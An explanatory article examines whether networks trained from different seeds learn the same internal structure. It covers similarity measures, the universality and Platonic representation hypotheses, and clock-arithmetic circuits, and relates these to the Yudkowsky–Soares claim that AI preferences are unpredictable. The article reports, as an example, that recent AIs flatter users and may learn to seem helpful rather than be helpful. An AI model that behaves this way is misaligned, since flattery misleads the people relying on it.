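# Stability of learned structure across neural network training runs as evidence of robust learning

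## What does it mean to learn something robustly?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which training sets automatically by working through examples. Training the same network twice on the same examples, but with different random choices, produces different numbers. The two results usually do the task about equally well, though, and researchers often find some of the same internal parts in both. Researchers haven't settled what these shared parts are evidence of, and the question has become part of a larger argument about whether anyone can predict what a powerful AI system would want.

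Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone can robustly train preferences into a powerful AI. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. In "You Don't Get What You Train For", chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that the preferences of a powerful AI might be so chaotic that "if you tried it twice, you'd get different results each time".

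Their reasoning starts from the fact that nobody writes an AI's drives by hand. Training reinforces whatever internal mechanism most easily produces better scores. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online companion, they compare the result to a squirrel, which hoards nuts without any concept of winter. Evolution could far more easily produce a blind urge to hoard than a squirrel that plans for its descendants. They argue that an AI would pick up makeshift drives in much the same way and would later begin to modify itself. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they write that it would use its existing preferences to decide which preferences to keep, so slight differences at the start could lead to very different preferences later. They mention people they know who trace their adult outlook to a single thought they had one day at age five, six or seven,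 and who are not sure the thought would have come, or mattered as much, two days later.

Variation of this kind is a problem for engineers whichever values result, because engineers want repeatable results. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Human Values Are Contingent*, arguing that the variation in human values is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to grow a mind to specification.

Zack M. Davis shares their fear of superintelligence but thinks this part of their case is wrong. He says somebody in 2006 who had only a description of the training algorithm could reasonably have guessed either that the resulting network depends on the data and the design according to principles people can study in advance, or that it depends wildly on the exact path training takes. Researchers have since investigated, and Davis calls what they found "regular". Draxler and colleagues (2018) found continuous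 paths of low error joining the end points of separate runs, where one might have expected isolated valleys with a different solution in each. Moschella and colleagues (2022), on Davis's reading, found that models trained on different data organise their internal representations so similarly that one model can reuse another's without extra training.

Davis also has an explanation for this. Many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, and training tends to land on simple behaviour because it takes up more of the space of possible settings. (The theory behind this idea is singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics.) He therefore rejects what he calls a naïve counting argument, which holds that nobody knows which AI will emerge from training because any number of AIs could pass the tests. That argument leaves out the most important fact, which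 is that training makes some of those AIs more likely than others. He also points out that developers now train language models using ratings from another language model instead of from people. This works for now, and Davis finds it hard to see how it could work at all if training were as unpredictable as the book suggests.

Davis still sees danger in not knowing which training data would imply the behaviour we want. He expects that danger to grow as AI systems generate more of the data and developers rely more on rewards they may have specified badly. Defenders of the book replied that this concedes most of what their argument needs. They said that nobody knows what the simplest function fitting a huge body of data is, and that it could look bizarre to the people who chose the data.

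That reply is fair, but it changes the question. Whether a second run would give the same result is separate from whether anybody wanted that result. Davis offers real evidence on the first question, but it comes from ordinary networks and mostly concerns their error rates and internal representations. The sentence about trying it twice concerns the preferences of a powerful AI that, on the authors' account, may have spent some time rewriting itself. No published experiment has produced such a system, so none has compared its preferences across runs.

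### What a training run produces

The adjustable numbers in a network are its weights. Write *w* for the whole list of them and *f_w* for the function the network computes with those weights, meaning the rule that takes each possible input to an output. The loss measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For *n* examples, each an input *x_i* with a correct answer *y_i*, it is an average penalty:

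L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

where ℓ is the penalty for a single answer. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice it looks at a small random batch of examples at each step. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds are about the mildest variation on an experiment that machine learning offers.

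Two training runs can produce networks that differ in nearly every weight but compute the same function. Suppose you swap two neurons, the simple units that make up a network, within a layer and keep all their connections. The list of weights changes but the function does not, because the order of the neurons does not affect the output. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! such orderings, roughly 9 × 10^157, all of which compute the same function. Two networks can also give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on new inputs, because the training data and the loss left more than one behaviour equally good. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

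The usual vocabulary for the parts inside a network draws heavily on *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay based on thousands of hours spent examining the neurons of image classifiers, chiefly InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. For example, one family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so *Zoom In* defines features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A layer's representation is all of its activity taken together.

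A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, and this arrangement is visible in the weights that connect it to the window and wheel detectors. Olah and colleagues worked out how the network builds its curve detectors, used that understanding to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and found that it behaved much like the original.

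Language models are now trained in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, and post-training then shapes the model's behavior. The earliest models had only pretraining, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, while more recent ones are also trained to solve mathematical problems and to give responses that another AI model rates highly.

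Much of the argument relies on two more terms. A capability is something a system can do, such as predict, plan or solve a task. A system's values are what its behaviour tends to bring about or favour when it could competently do otherwise. For example, a model may be capable of writing both a blunt review of a bad manuscript and a flattering one. Which one it gives a hopeful author, when nothing prevents it from giving the other, reflects its values. This definition of values takes no position on whether anything inside the model should be called wanting.

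### Three meanings of "robust"

People call a learned structure robust when it recurs across training runs. Recurrence is measured by training networks with *k* different seeds and counting how many contain the structure, under a stated test of sameness. It is a property of the training procedure, and it cannot be measured from a single network.

Researchers also call a structure robust when it survives small changes to the weights. This can be tested on a single network by adding a small disturbance *δ* to its weights *w* and checking whether *f_(w+δ)* still does what *f_w* did. They also use the word for a structure that keeps working off-distribution, on inputs unlike those seen in training. People outside the field usually have this last meaning in mind, and it is the one that safety depends on.

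Learned behavior can recur across learners and withstand small disturbances but still fail when conditions change. Suppose every student at a driving school takes the same lessons, in varying order, on dry summer roads. They all learn to brake hard when the car in front stops, and they still do so after a bad night's sleep or when they remember the lesson slightly wrong. When they brake this way on ice in January, they all slide off the road.

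All the students also learn to park by a memorised recipe, turning the wheel fully at one exact moment and turning it back after a count of two. This recipe recurs as well, but a small change to what a student has stored is enough to break it, since a student who misremembers the count by half a second hits the kerb. Only one student, whose lessons happened to come in an unusual order, has learned to brake early and gently. On dry roads this habit earns the same mark as the ordinary one, but on ice it is the only one that works.

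If an examiner compared driving students in August and found that nearly all of them braked alike, the examiner would learn something about the school but not how the students would brake in January.

### From recurrence to values

Recurrence is comparatively easy to measure, which makes it tempting as a stand-in for the things that are hard to measure. The reasoning that would justify using it that way has four steps:

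1. The same structure appears in independently trained networks.
2. Therefore the data and the architecture (the network's fixed wiring plan) force it to appear.
3. Therefore it will hold off-distribution.
4. Therefore the same is true of the network's values.

Davis does not defend this whole chain, and he would probably object to the last two steps. Stating it in full is still useful because each step can fail, and a finding about the first claim is easily mistaken for a finding about the last.

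Two runs can appear to have learned the same feature when they have not. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies. These are importantly different features, but they would fire on many of the same photographs, so their activations would be closely correlated. If one run learned the first and another learned the second, a researcher relying on correlation would wrongly report that the same feature had recurred.

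When a structure recurs across runs that differ only in their seeds, the cause might be something the runs share besides the data and the architecture, such as the training algorithm, the step size or the scale of the starting weights. The number of runs matters too. If ten out of ten runs show a structure, the true rate at which runs lack it could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (the solution of (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 for *p*), and ten is a lot of runs when each one is expensive. Agreement among a handful of networks is therefore limited evidence that the structure is forced.

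The step to unfamiliar inputs is weaker still, because every run can learn the same mistake from the data. If a pattern holds throughout the training examples and nowhere else, every run may come to rely on it, and then they will all fail on inputs where it doesn't hold. Davis himself cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who showed that image classifiers often rely on patterns their programmers didn't have in mind. These patterns do help predict the right label, but they make no sense to humans, and tiny alterations to an image can disrupt them.

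Training data may not determine a model's values at all. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the data do not clearly separate doing what is helpful from doing what makes a person say you are being helpful. Different runs might therefore learn different targets, which would support the line about trying it twice. But the runs might also all learn the same wrong target, and the example Yudkowsky and Soares give fits a little awkwardly with their claim of chaos. They describe flattery of users as a general tendency of recent AIs that theory had predicted for decades, and a failure that people can predict decades ahead is a regular one. There are separate arguments for expecting values to recur less reliably than capabilities, but this example is not one of them.

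Conversely, a structure that does not recur across training runs may still be sound, like the odd student's gentle braking, and two networks with different internal wiring may compute the same function on every input that matters.

### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks contain the same parts is called the universality hypothesis, and it predates the quarrel over the book. Researchers had already suggested a similar idea, "convergent learning", before Olah and colleagues made universality the last of three claims they offered in 2020 as a basis for studying networks neuron by neuron: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claims speculative and modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims still stand, but the third, that cells form in roughly the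 way crystals do, was wrong.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that nearly all features and circuits recur across models. If so, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it to look up the contents of each new network. The weak form is that only some recur, so part of what people learn from one model transfers and they must work out the rest afresh. If even the weak form proved mostly false, Olah and colleagues thought, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. The group wanted to know whether studying one network could help them understand the next. They drew no conclusions about unfamiliar inputs or about values.

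The hypothesis covers different architectures and tasks as well as different seeds, so runs that differ only in their seeds are its easiest test. If features commonly failed to recur even across those runs, the strong form would be in serious doubt. Recurrence would be consistent with the strong form, but would not show that features also recur across architectures and tasks.

In 2020 the evidence for the hypothesis was thin. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They had also found a less obvious feature in these networks, which responds to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other and seems to help find the edges of objects. They had seen such low-level features form in networks trained on photographs of places as well as on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures.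 They suspected from this that the hypothesis was true, but they called their evidence anecdotal and did not know whether other kinds of features also recur across networks. They thought a proper demonstration would require characterizing several features and showing that those features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. It would then require finding them across several layers of each model and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them every time.

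## How can one tell that two runs learned the same structure?

Counting how many runs contain a structure requires an agreement criterion, a rule for deciding when two networks' internal representations count as the same. Comparing the weights one by one does not work because two networks can have the same neurons in a different order.

Rotation causes a subtler problem. Suppose a researcher shows a network *n* inputs and records the activity of one layer in a table *X*, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The next layer multiplies this table by its weights *W*. Now take any invertible matrix *A*, which mixes the columns in a way that someone could later undo, and replace *X* with *XA* and *W* with *A⁻¹W*:

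(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW

Every number in the table may have changed, but the next layer receives the same input as before. *A* can be a rotation, for example. Ordinary neurons each apply a non-linear function separately, so the earlier weights cannot always produce the rotated table. They can if the step is linear, and the loss does not favour one set of axes over another in that case.

A useful measure therefore has to ignore some differences, and it is hard to decide which. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that it should ignore reordering, rotation, reflection and overall scaling, but not every invertible *A*. One of their reasons is that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible changes will generally give the same score whatever the layer has learned. They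 also found that networks from different seeds share their largest directions of variation. A measure that ignores all stretching would score this no higher than agreement on the smallest directions alone.

### Matching neurons

The simplest way to compare networks whose neurons may be in a different order is to match the neurons in pairs. According to Kornblith and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2015) computed the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in another, then looked for the pairing with the highest total correlation. Wang and colleagues (2018) searched for matching groups instead of pairs. Two groups matched if each neuron in one was nearly a weighted sum of neurons in the other. In the middle layers, they found only very small groups.

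One-to-one matching does not handle rotation, which matters because a feature need not line up with any one neuron. If one network has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and a second network holds the same information rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron in the second is an even mixture of the original two. The best correlation between neurons in the two networks is then 0.71. If the rotation mixes 100 such neurons evenly, the best correlation falls to 0.1. A researcher who relied on matching would then report almost no agreement between networks that differ only in their choice of axes.

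### Comparing tables of similarities

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, avoids the problem by comparing inputs instead of neurons. For each network, it takes the table of similarities between every pair of inputs, where similarity means the dot product of their activity, and then measures how alike the two tables are. Rotating the neurons leaves these similarities unchanged. With *X* and *Y* the activity of two layers on the same inputs, and the average of each column already subtracted, the linear version is:

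CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. A 2025 survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities, with each table treated as one long vector.

To test the measure, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked up the most similar layer of another, which should be the one in the same position. CKA identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time. Versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that is largely unaffected by invertible changes, did so between 1 and 15 per cent of the time. Earlier researchers using such methods had concluded that the middle layers of separately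 trained networks had little in common, so changing the measure reversed the finding.

The test is circular in that it assumes layers in the same position correspond. High CKA can also come from a small part of what a layer contains. Kornblith's group found that two of their networks shared mainly the directions with the largest variance. In the layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten directions, and they had ten classes to tell apart.

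### Comparing neighbours

A looser measure discards the size of the similarities and keeps only which inputs lie close together. For each input *i*, list its *k* nearest neighbours in model A, written N_A(i), and its *k* nearest in model B. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share that the two lists have in common over all *m* inputs:

overlap = (1 / mk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, preferred this measure after finding only a very weak trend with CKA. They thought CKA was too strict for their purposes, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

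The two measures can give different results. For example, model A might place four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, while model B places them at 0, 1, 4 and 20. The six distances between pairs of inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 in model A and 1, 3, 4, 16, 19 and 20 in model B, with the pairs in the same order in both lists. Each input therefore has the same *k* nearest neighbours in both models, and the overlap is 1 for any *k*.

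For CKA, subtract the averages, which gives −2.75, −1.75, 0.25 and 4.25 for A and −6.25, −5.25, −2.25 and 13.75 for B. On a line, linear CKA is just the squared correlation:

CKA = 84.25² / (28.75 × 260.75) ≈ 0.95

CKA is below 1 because the last input lies much further out in model B. Whether 0.95 counts as agreement depends on the chosen tolerance.

CKA can also stay high when nearest-neighbour overlap falls. Suppose a third model places the inputs at 1, 0, 4 and 20, which swaps the first two. Its CKA with model A is still 0.92 because the one distant input dominates the sum, but the overlap at *k* = 1 drops to 0.75 because the third input has a different nearest neighbour.

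### Swapping parts

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, whereas CKA and neighbour overlap only describe how a representation is arranged. A researcher runs an input through the first layers of one network, passes the result through a small connecting layer, and feeds the output to the last layers of another network. The researcher trains only the connecting layer. If the hybrid still performs well, the two networks hold compatible information at that point. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), whose work Huh and colleagues recount, joined a classifier trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places, and the hybrid still performed well. The early layers were easier to exchange than the late ones.

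*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes stitching as a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable. Stitching does rigorously test whether one network can use the other's representation. But the connecting layer can undo any invertible linear map *A* between them, so a stitched network that performs well is no evidence that the two networks arrange their inputs in the same way.

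Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, did without the trained connection. They trained the same autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, several times on images of handwritten digits. The compressed codes landed in different places each time, but the distances between them were nearly the same, as if someone had rotated the whole picture. Moschella's group therefore describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. If *e_x* is a network's code for input *x* and *a₁* to *a_q* are the anchors, the relative representation is:

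r_x = (cos(e_x, e_a₁), …, cos(e_x, e_a_q))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two codes. Angles do not change under rotation, reflection or rescaling, so two networks whose codes differ only in these ways have identical relative representations. A component trained on these representations can take its input from either network.

The group tested the assumption that differences between real networks are of this kind, using FastText and Word2Vec, two systems that represent words as lists of numbers and had learned from different data. For about 20,000 shared words, the raw codes had no neighbours in common. After conversion with 300 anchors, shared neighbours made up 34 to 39 per cent of all neighbours found in either system, and the closest match to a word in the other system was usually the word itself. The reuse without extra training that Davis cites therefore depends on this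 conversion.

Moschella and colleagues also trained about 2,000 models on one classification task, varying the seed, the number of layers and many other settings. More accurate models tended to have representations closer to those of a good reference model.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues generalized such observations in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and a network that learns well enough from either should end up representing the same underlying reality.

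"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compares 78 vision models with one another. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks gave each picture similar neighbours, while weak models differed from one another more. The paper then compares vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia for the vision models and the pictures' captions for the language models. It measures how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours match those of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

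The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two in ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this means strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with much left to explain. They also accept that two kinds of data may carry different information, since a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that systems built for one narrow task may never converge.

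Some philosophical replies accept the alignment but reject the conclusion. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the appeal to a Platonic reality unmotivated, arguing that a statistical model of reality in this sense is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a stronger account of what fixes the meaning of an internal state, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation. For example, if a fur detector and a dog detector fire on the same photographs, no score computed on those photographs could distinguish them. The paper proposes examining what networks do with their representations in a task.

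### What chance alone produces

A score of 0.16 means little without knowing what unrelated models would score. In a set of *m* inputs, each input has *m* − 1 possible neighbours, so two unrelated lists of *k* neighbours share a fraction *k*/(*m* − 1) on average. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01. The models in Huh's study scored far above this level, even though they shared few neighbours.

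CKA's baseline is much less convenient because it grows with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. For example, if two unrelated representations each spread evenly over 500 directions, their expected CKA on 1,024 inputs is about 0.49. Larger models have wider layers, so their raw scores can rise with size even if their representations are no more alike. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so having more layers also raises the score expected by chance.

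Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly re-pair the pictures and captions, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. They set a threshold *τ* that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score *s* to (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or to zero if *s* is below *τ*. If the final score is a maximum over layers, they also take the maximum in every shuffle.

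They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on the distances, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

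Two more papers soon disputed the Aristotelian account. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set of test inputs, in one case to a million pairs. Overlap among a fixed number of neighbours collapsed, and they inferred that the models share only coarse structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) objected that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in the scale at which they compare it. It used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and reported agreement on global structure after all.

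### Putting the criteria in order

All four groups were studying much the same kind of model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that they reached different conclusions partly because they applied different criteria. An agreement criterion, in their definition, consists of a relation among the inputs, a way of measuring how far two models differ on it, a tolerance, and a procedure for choosing layers and correcting for chance. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The main relations, from weakest to strongest, are:

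1. Each input has the same *k* nearest neighbours.
2. Each input has all the others in the same order of distance.
3. All the distances, between any two inputs, come in the same order.
4. All the distances match after multiplying one model's by a single number.
5. All the distances are equal.

Models A and B in the example above pass the first three tests and fail the last two. Linear CKA is 1 only for pairs that pass the fourth test. It was only a little below 1 in that example, but Shi and colleagues prove that two representations can have all their distances in the same order and still have a CKA close to zero. Comparing spanning trees falls outside the main sequence of tests, because two models can have matching trees without matching neighbours, or the reverse.

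The Platonic claim is about the top of the list, because the idealised learners in Huh's mathematical argument agree on every distance, but the evidence for it comes from the bottom. Koepke's collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because adding inputs brings the ten nearest closer, so the same *k* tests finer detail. About 88 per cent of the tree links that vision and language models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of You's global agreement repeats local agreement.

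Gröger's result is the most fragile. Shi and colleagues found that when the score is a maximum over layers, the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, and it can grow faster with model size than the real score does. Among the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned a rising trend (a rank correlation of 0.68 with size) into a falling one (−0.85). Among the Pythia models, the trend still rose after correction (0.89), although the researchers had predicted a drop. When they fixed the layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families tested. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. The LLaMA-1 trends are weak evidence either way because they come from only three model sizes.

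Another of their checks is more worrying for the whole dispute, because it shows that the result can depend on an easily overlooked preparatory step. Huh's group had clipped extreme activity values before rescaling each input's activity to a standard length. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping for one family of language models, BLOOMZ, at a middle layer, the trend with size went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, so bigger models looked less alike rather than more.

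Vision and language models also disagree about which things are further apart. If they differed mainly as A and B do, by a stretching that keeps the distances in order, fitting the best such stretching should account for much of the gap between them. After Shi's group allowed for a plain rescaling and shift, it accounted for only a further 0.04 to 0.12 per cent. A weaker criterion allows some of this disagreement without removing it.

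### Agreement that is reliable across runs

Most of this evidence comes from comparing finished models that differ in many ways at once. Shi and colleagues also compared four pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their seeds. Each time the set of test inputs doubled, neighbour overlap fell by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14 per cent between two vision models, and by less than 1 per cent within the Pythia pairs. Runs that differ only in their seeds seem to agree on fine detail as well as coarse structure, though four pairs is a small sample.

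For claims about recurrence, their definition of reliable agreement is the most useful part of the work. Fix a criterion *Q*, and train two models independently. Let *p_Q* be the probability that the pair meets *Q*, taking into account the luck of the seeds and of the training sample. Agreement under *Q* is reliable at level 1 − *δ* if:

p_Q ≥ 1 − δ

The experiments set *δ* to 0.1 and required 95 per cent confidence that *p_Q* was above 0.9 before agreement counted as reliable. Even if every pair agrees, meeting this standard takes 29 separate pairs, or 58 training runs.

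They proved what should happen in two simple cases. One is a linear autoencoder, where two runs can differ by an invertible matrix *A* that the output layer undoes. Under ordinary gradient descent, the starting weights determine *A*, and more data does not make the runs agree. In their simulations, none of 48 pairs agreed on neighbours, scaled distances or CKA at any sample size, within tolerances set beforehand. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably on all three from 4,096 examples upwards. The other case concerns two objectives that both teach a network to place related inputs close together. In an idealised model, the distances between inputs should have the same order under both objectives but different values.

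The researchers recorded their predictions in advance and then tested them on image networks that don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions. With weight decay, the runs agreed as expected. Without it, the runs were predicted to disagree on neighbours, but with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs agreed. Small starting weights, which the theory treats as a good substitute for weight decay, did not work as well. For the two objectives, the runs agreed less than predicted. All 64 pairs disagreed even on neighbours, and the best stretching removed only about 15 per cent of the remaining difference, whereas the idealised model implies it should remove all of it. These results don't refute the theorems, but they mean that nobody can yet use the theorems to predict which criteria two real networks will meet.

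"The same structure" has no meaning until someone specifies a criterion, the test inputs and a chance baseline. The right criterion depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who wants to move a component from one network to another needs stitching to work and can ignore the distances. None of these scores is enough to show that two runs will treat unfamiliar inputs alike, because each score covers only the inputs used to compute it.

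## Which features and circuits recur across runs?

Networks are easiest to compare when they are small enough for researchers to work out the whole algorithm. Researchers often use modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. The network receives two numbers *a* and *b*, each below some *p* (usually a prime such as 59 or 113), and must output the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by *p*. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it has to learn even their order from the examples.

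### Several ways to add on a clock

Nanda and colleagues (2023) took apart a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that had learned addition modulo 113. It had placed the numbers around several circles. On a circle of frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The network adds the angles of *a* and *b* by trigonometry and scores every possible answer *c* with roughly this sum, which has one term for each circle:

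score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours (with *k* = 1, the next number up scores 0.998), so the network combines several, five in this case.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and described another, the pizza, which averages the positions of *a* and *b* instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of the two positions is:

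cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle the network needs, and doubling that angle gives the answer. This works poorly when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint then falls close to the centre. With *p* = 59 and *k* = 1, two numbers that are 29 apart have a midpoint only 3 per cent of the way from the centre to the circle. On the circle with *k* = 2 the same two numbers almost coincide, so one circle can handle pairs that the other handles poorly.

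Zhong's group found that transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with attention fixed to a plain average tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Small changes to the settings or starting weights could change which one a network learned, and some networks ran both in parallel.

Runs that use the same method may still use different circles, because for a prime *p* all the frequencies work equally well. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant preserves the addition table but turns one frequency into another. Modulo 113, there are 56 frequencies to choose from. If two runs each used five chosen at random, they would have none in common about 61 per cent of the time.

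*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested the universality hypothesis on a broader family of tasks, which use mathematical groups. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one after another always amounts to a single operation in the set, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. The network is given two operations, *a* and *b*, and must output the combined one. The paper proposes an algorithm in which each operation *g* has a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network scores an answer *c* by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when *c* is the right answer because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to the clock.

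A group can have several such sets of matrices. For example, the shuffles of five cards have seven basic ones. Chughtai and colleagues could describe all the possible circuits in advance, but which of them a network learned, and in what order, varied arbitrarily. This supports the weak form of the universality hypothesis and counts against the strong form. Stander and colleagues (2023) examined networks trained on the same shuffling task and reported a different algorithm, based on subgroups, so even access to every weight did not settle what the networks had learned.

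McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas differ only in detail. On their account, every network carries out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 5. A prime modulus *p* can't be split into smaller factors to supply such remainders, but each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and a few circles together leave only one.

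How much recurs in modular addition depends on the level of description. Runs use different frequencies, often use the same method if they share a design, and on McCracken's account always implement the same abstract algorithm. But a more abstract description fits more circuits, so agreement at that level is less informative. For example, "the network adds" is true of every successful run, whatever its circuit looks like.

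### Attention heads in retrained language models

Nobody can yet read a whole language model this way, so researchers compare selected parts. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier words to the current one. One well-known kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. The team retrained the whole network for every seed, using 50 seeds for each of 24 designs with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each of two versions of the twelve-layer GPT-2-small, for a total of 1,210 training runs.

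For any piece of text, a head produces a table showing how much weight each word places on itself and on each earlier word. These tables are easy to compare between networks because their rows and columns stand for words, not neurons. Let *s(h, h′)* be the cosine similarity between the tables of two heads, averaged over 100 test prompts. To find the stability of a head *h*, take its best match in the same layer of each other run, then average over those runs. With *N* runs:

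S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ max s(h, h′)

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the heads' average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the output. The dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so most heads without a match in the same layer had no match in other layers either.

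It is hard to know how much disagreement 0.70 represents. Attention weights are never negative, so heads with unrelated jobs still get a positive score. Take one head that attends only to the current word and another that spreads its attention evenly over every word so far. On a prompt of *T* words, their similarity is:

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) / T)

Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply as prompts get longer, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between words. Some of the drop may come from the floor on the stability score, which falls from 0.68 for five-word prompts to 0.30 for fifty-word prompts.

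Redundancy also affects the scores. Heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, so almost any of them has a good match in another run. Heads in the middle layers are the most distinctive, which makes them harder to match.

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that also helped runs agree in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, made the heads more stable. Bali's group compared the Adam training method with AdamW, which includes this penalty. AdamW clearly raised stability in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all the models built from attention alone, while leaving the quality of their predictions nearly unchanged. One possible reason is that it limits the growth of the weights. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head looks for, tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more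 than two layers, although it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (In two-layer models it means nothing, because any two points lie on a line.)

Bali's group also switched off each head in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more. They suggest that the most critical components may be the hardest to reproduce, but the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, so this is better read as a warning than as a finding.

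Each head adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read, so different heads can still produce the same total. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, compared using CKA, was more alike between runs than the heads, compared using attention similarity. The two measures have different scales and chance levels, so the comparison is loose, but the finding would help explain why the models perform equally well. It also suggests that a circuit defined as a list of particular heads should recur less than one defined by what those heads jointly write to the stream.

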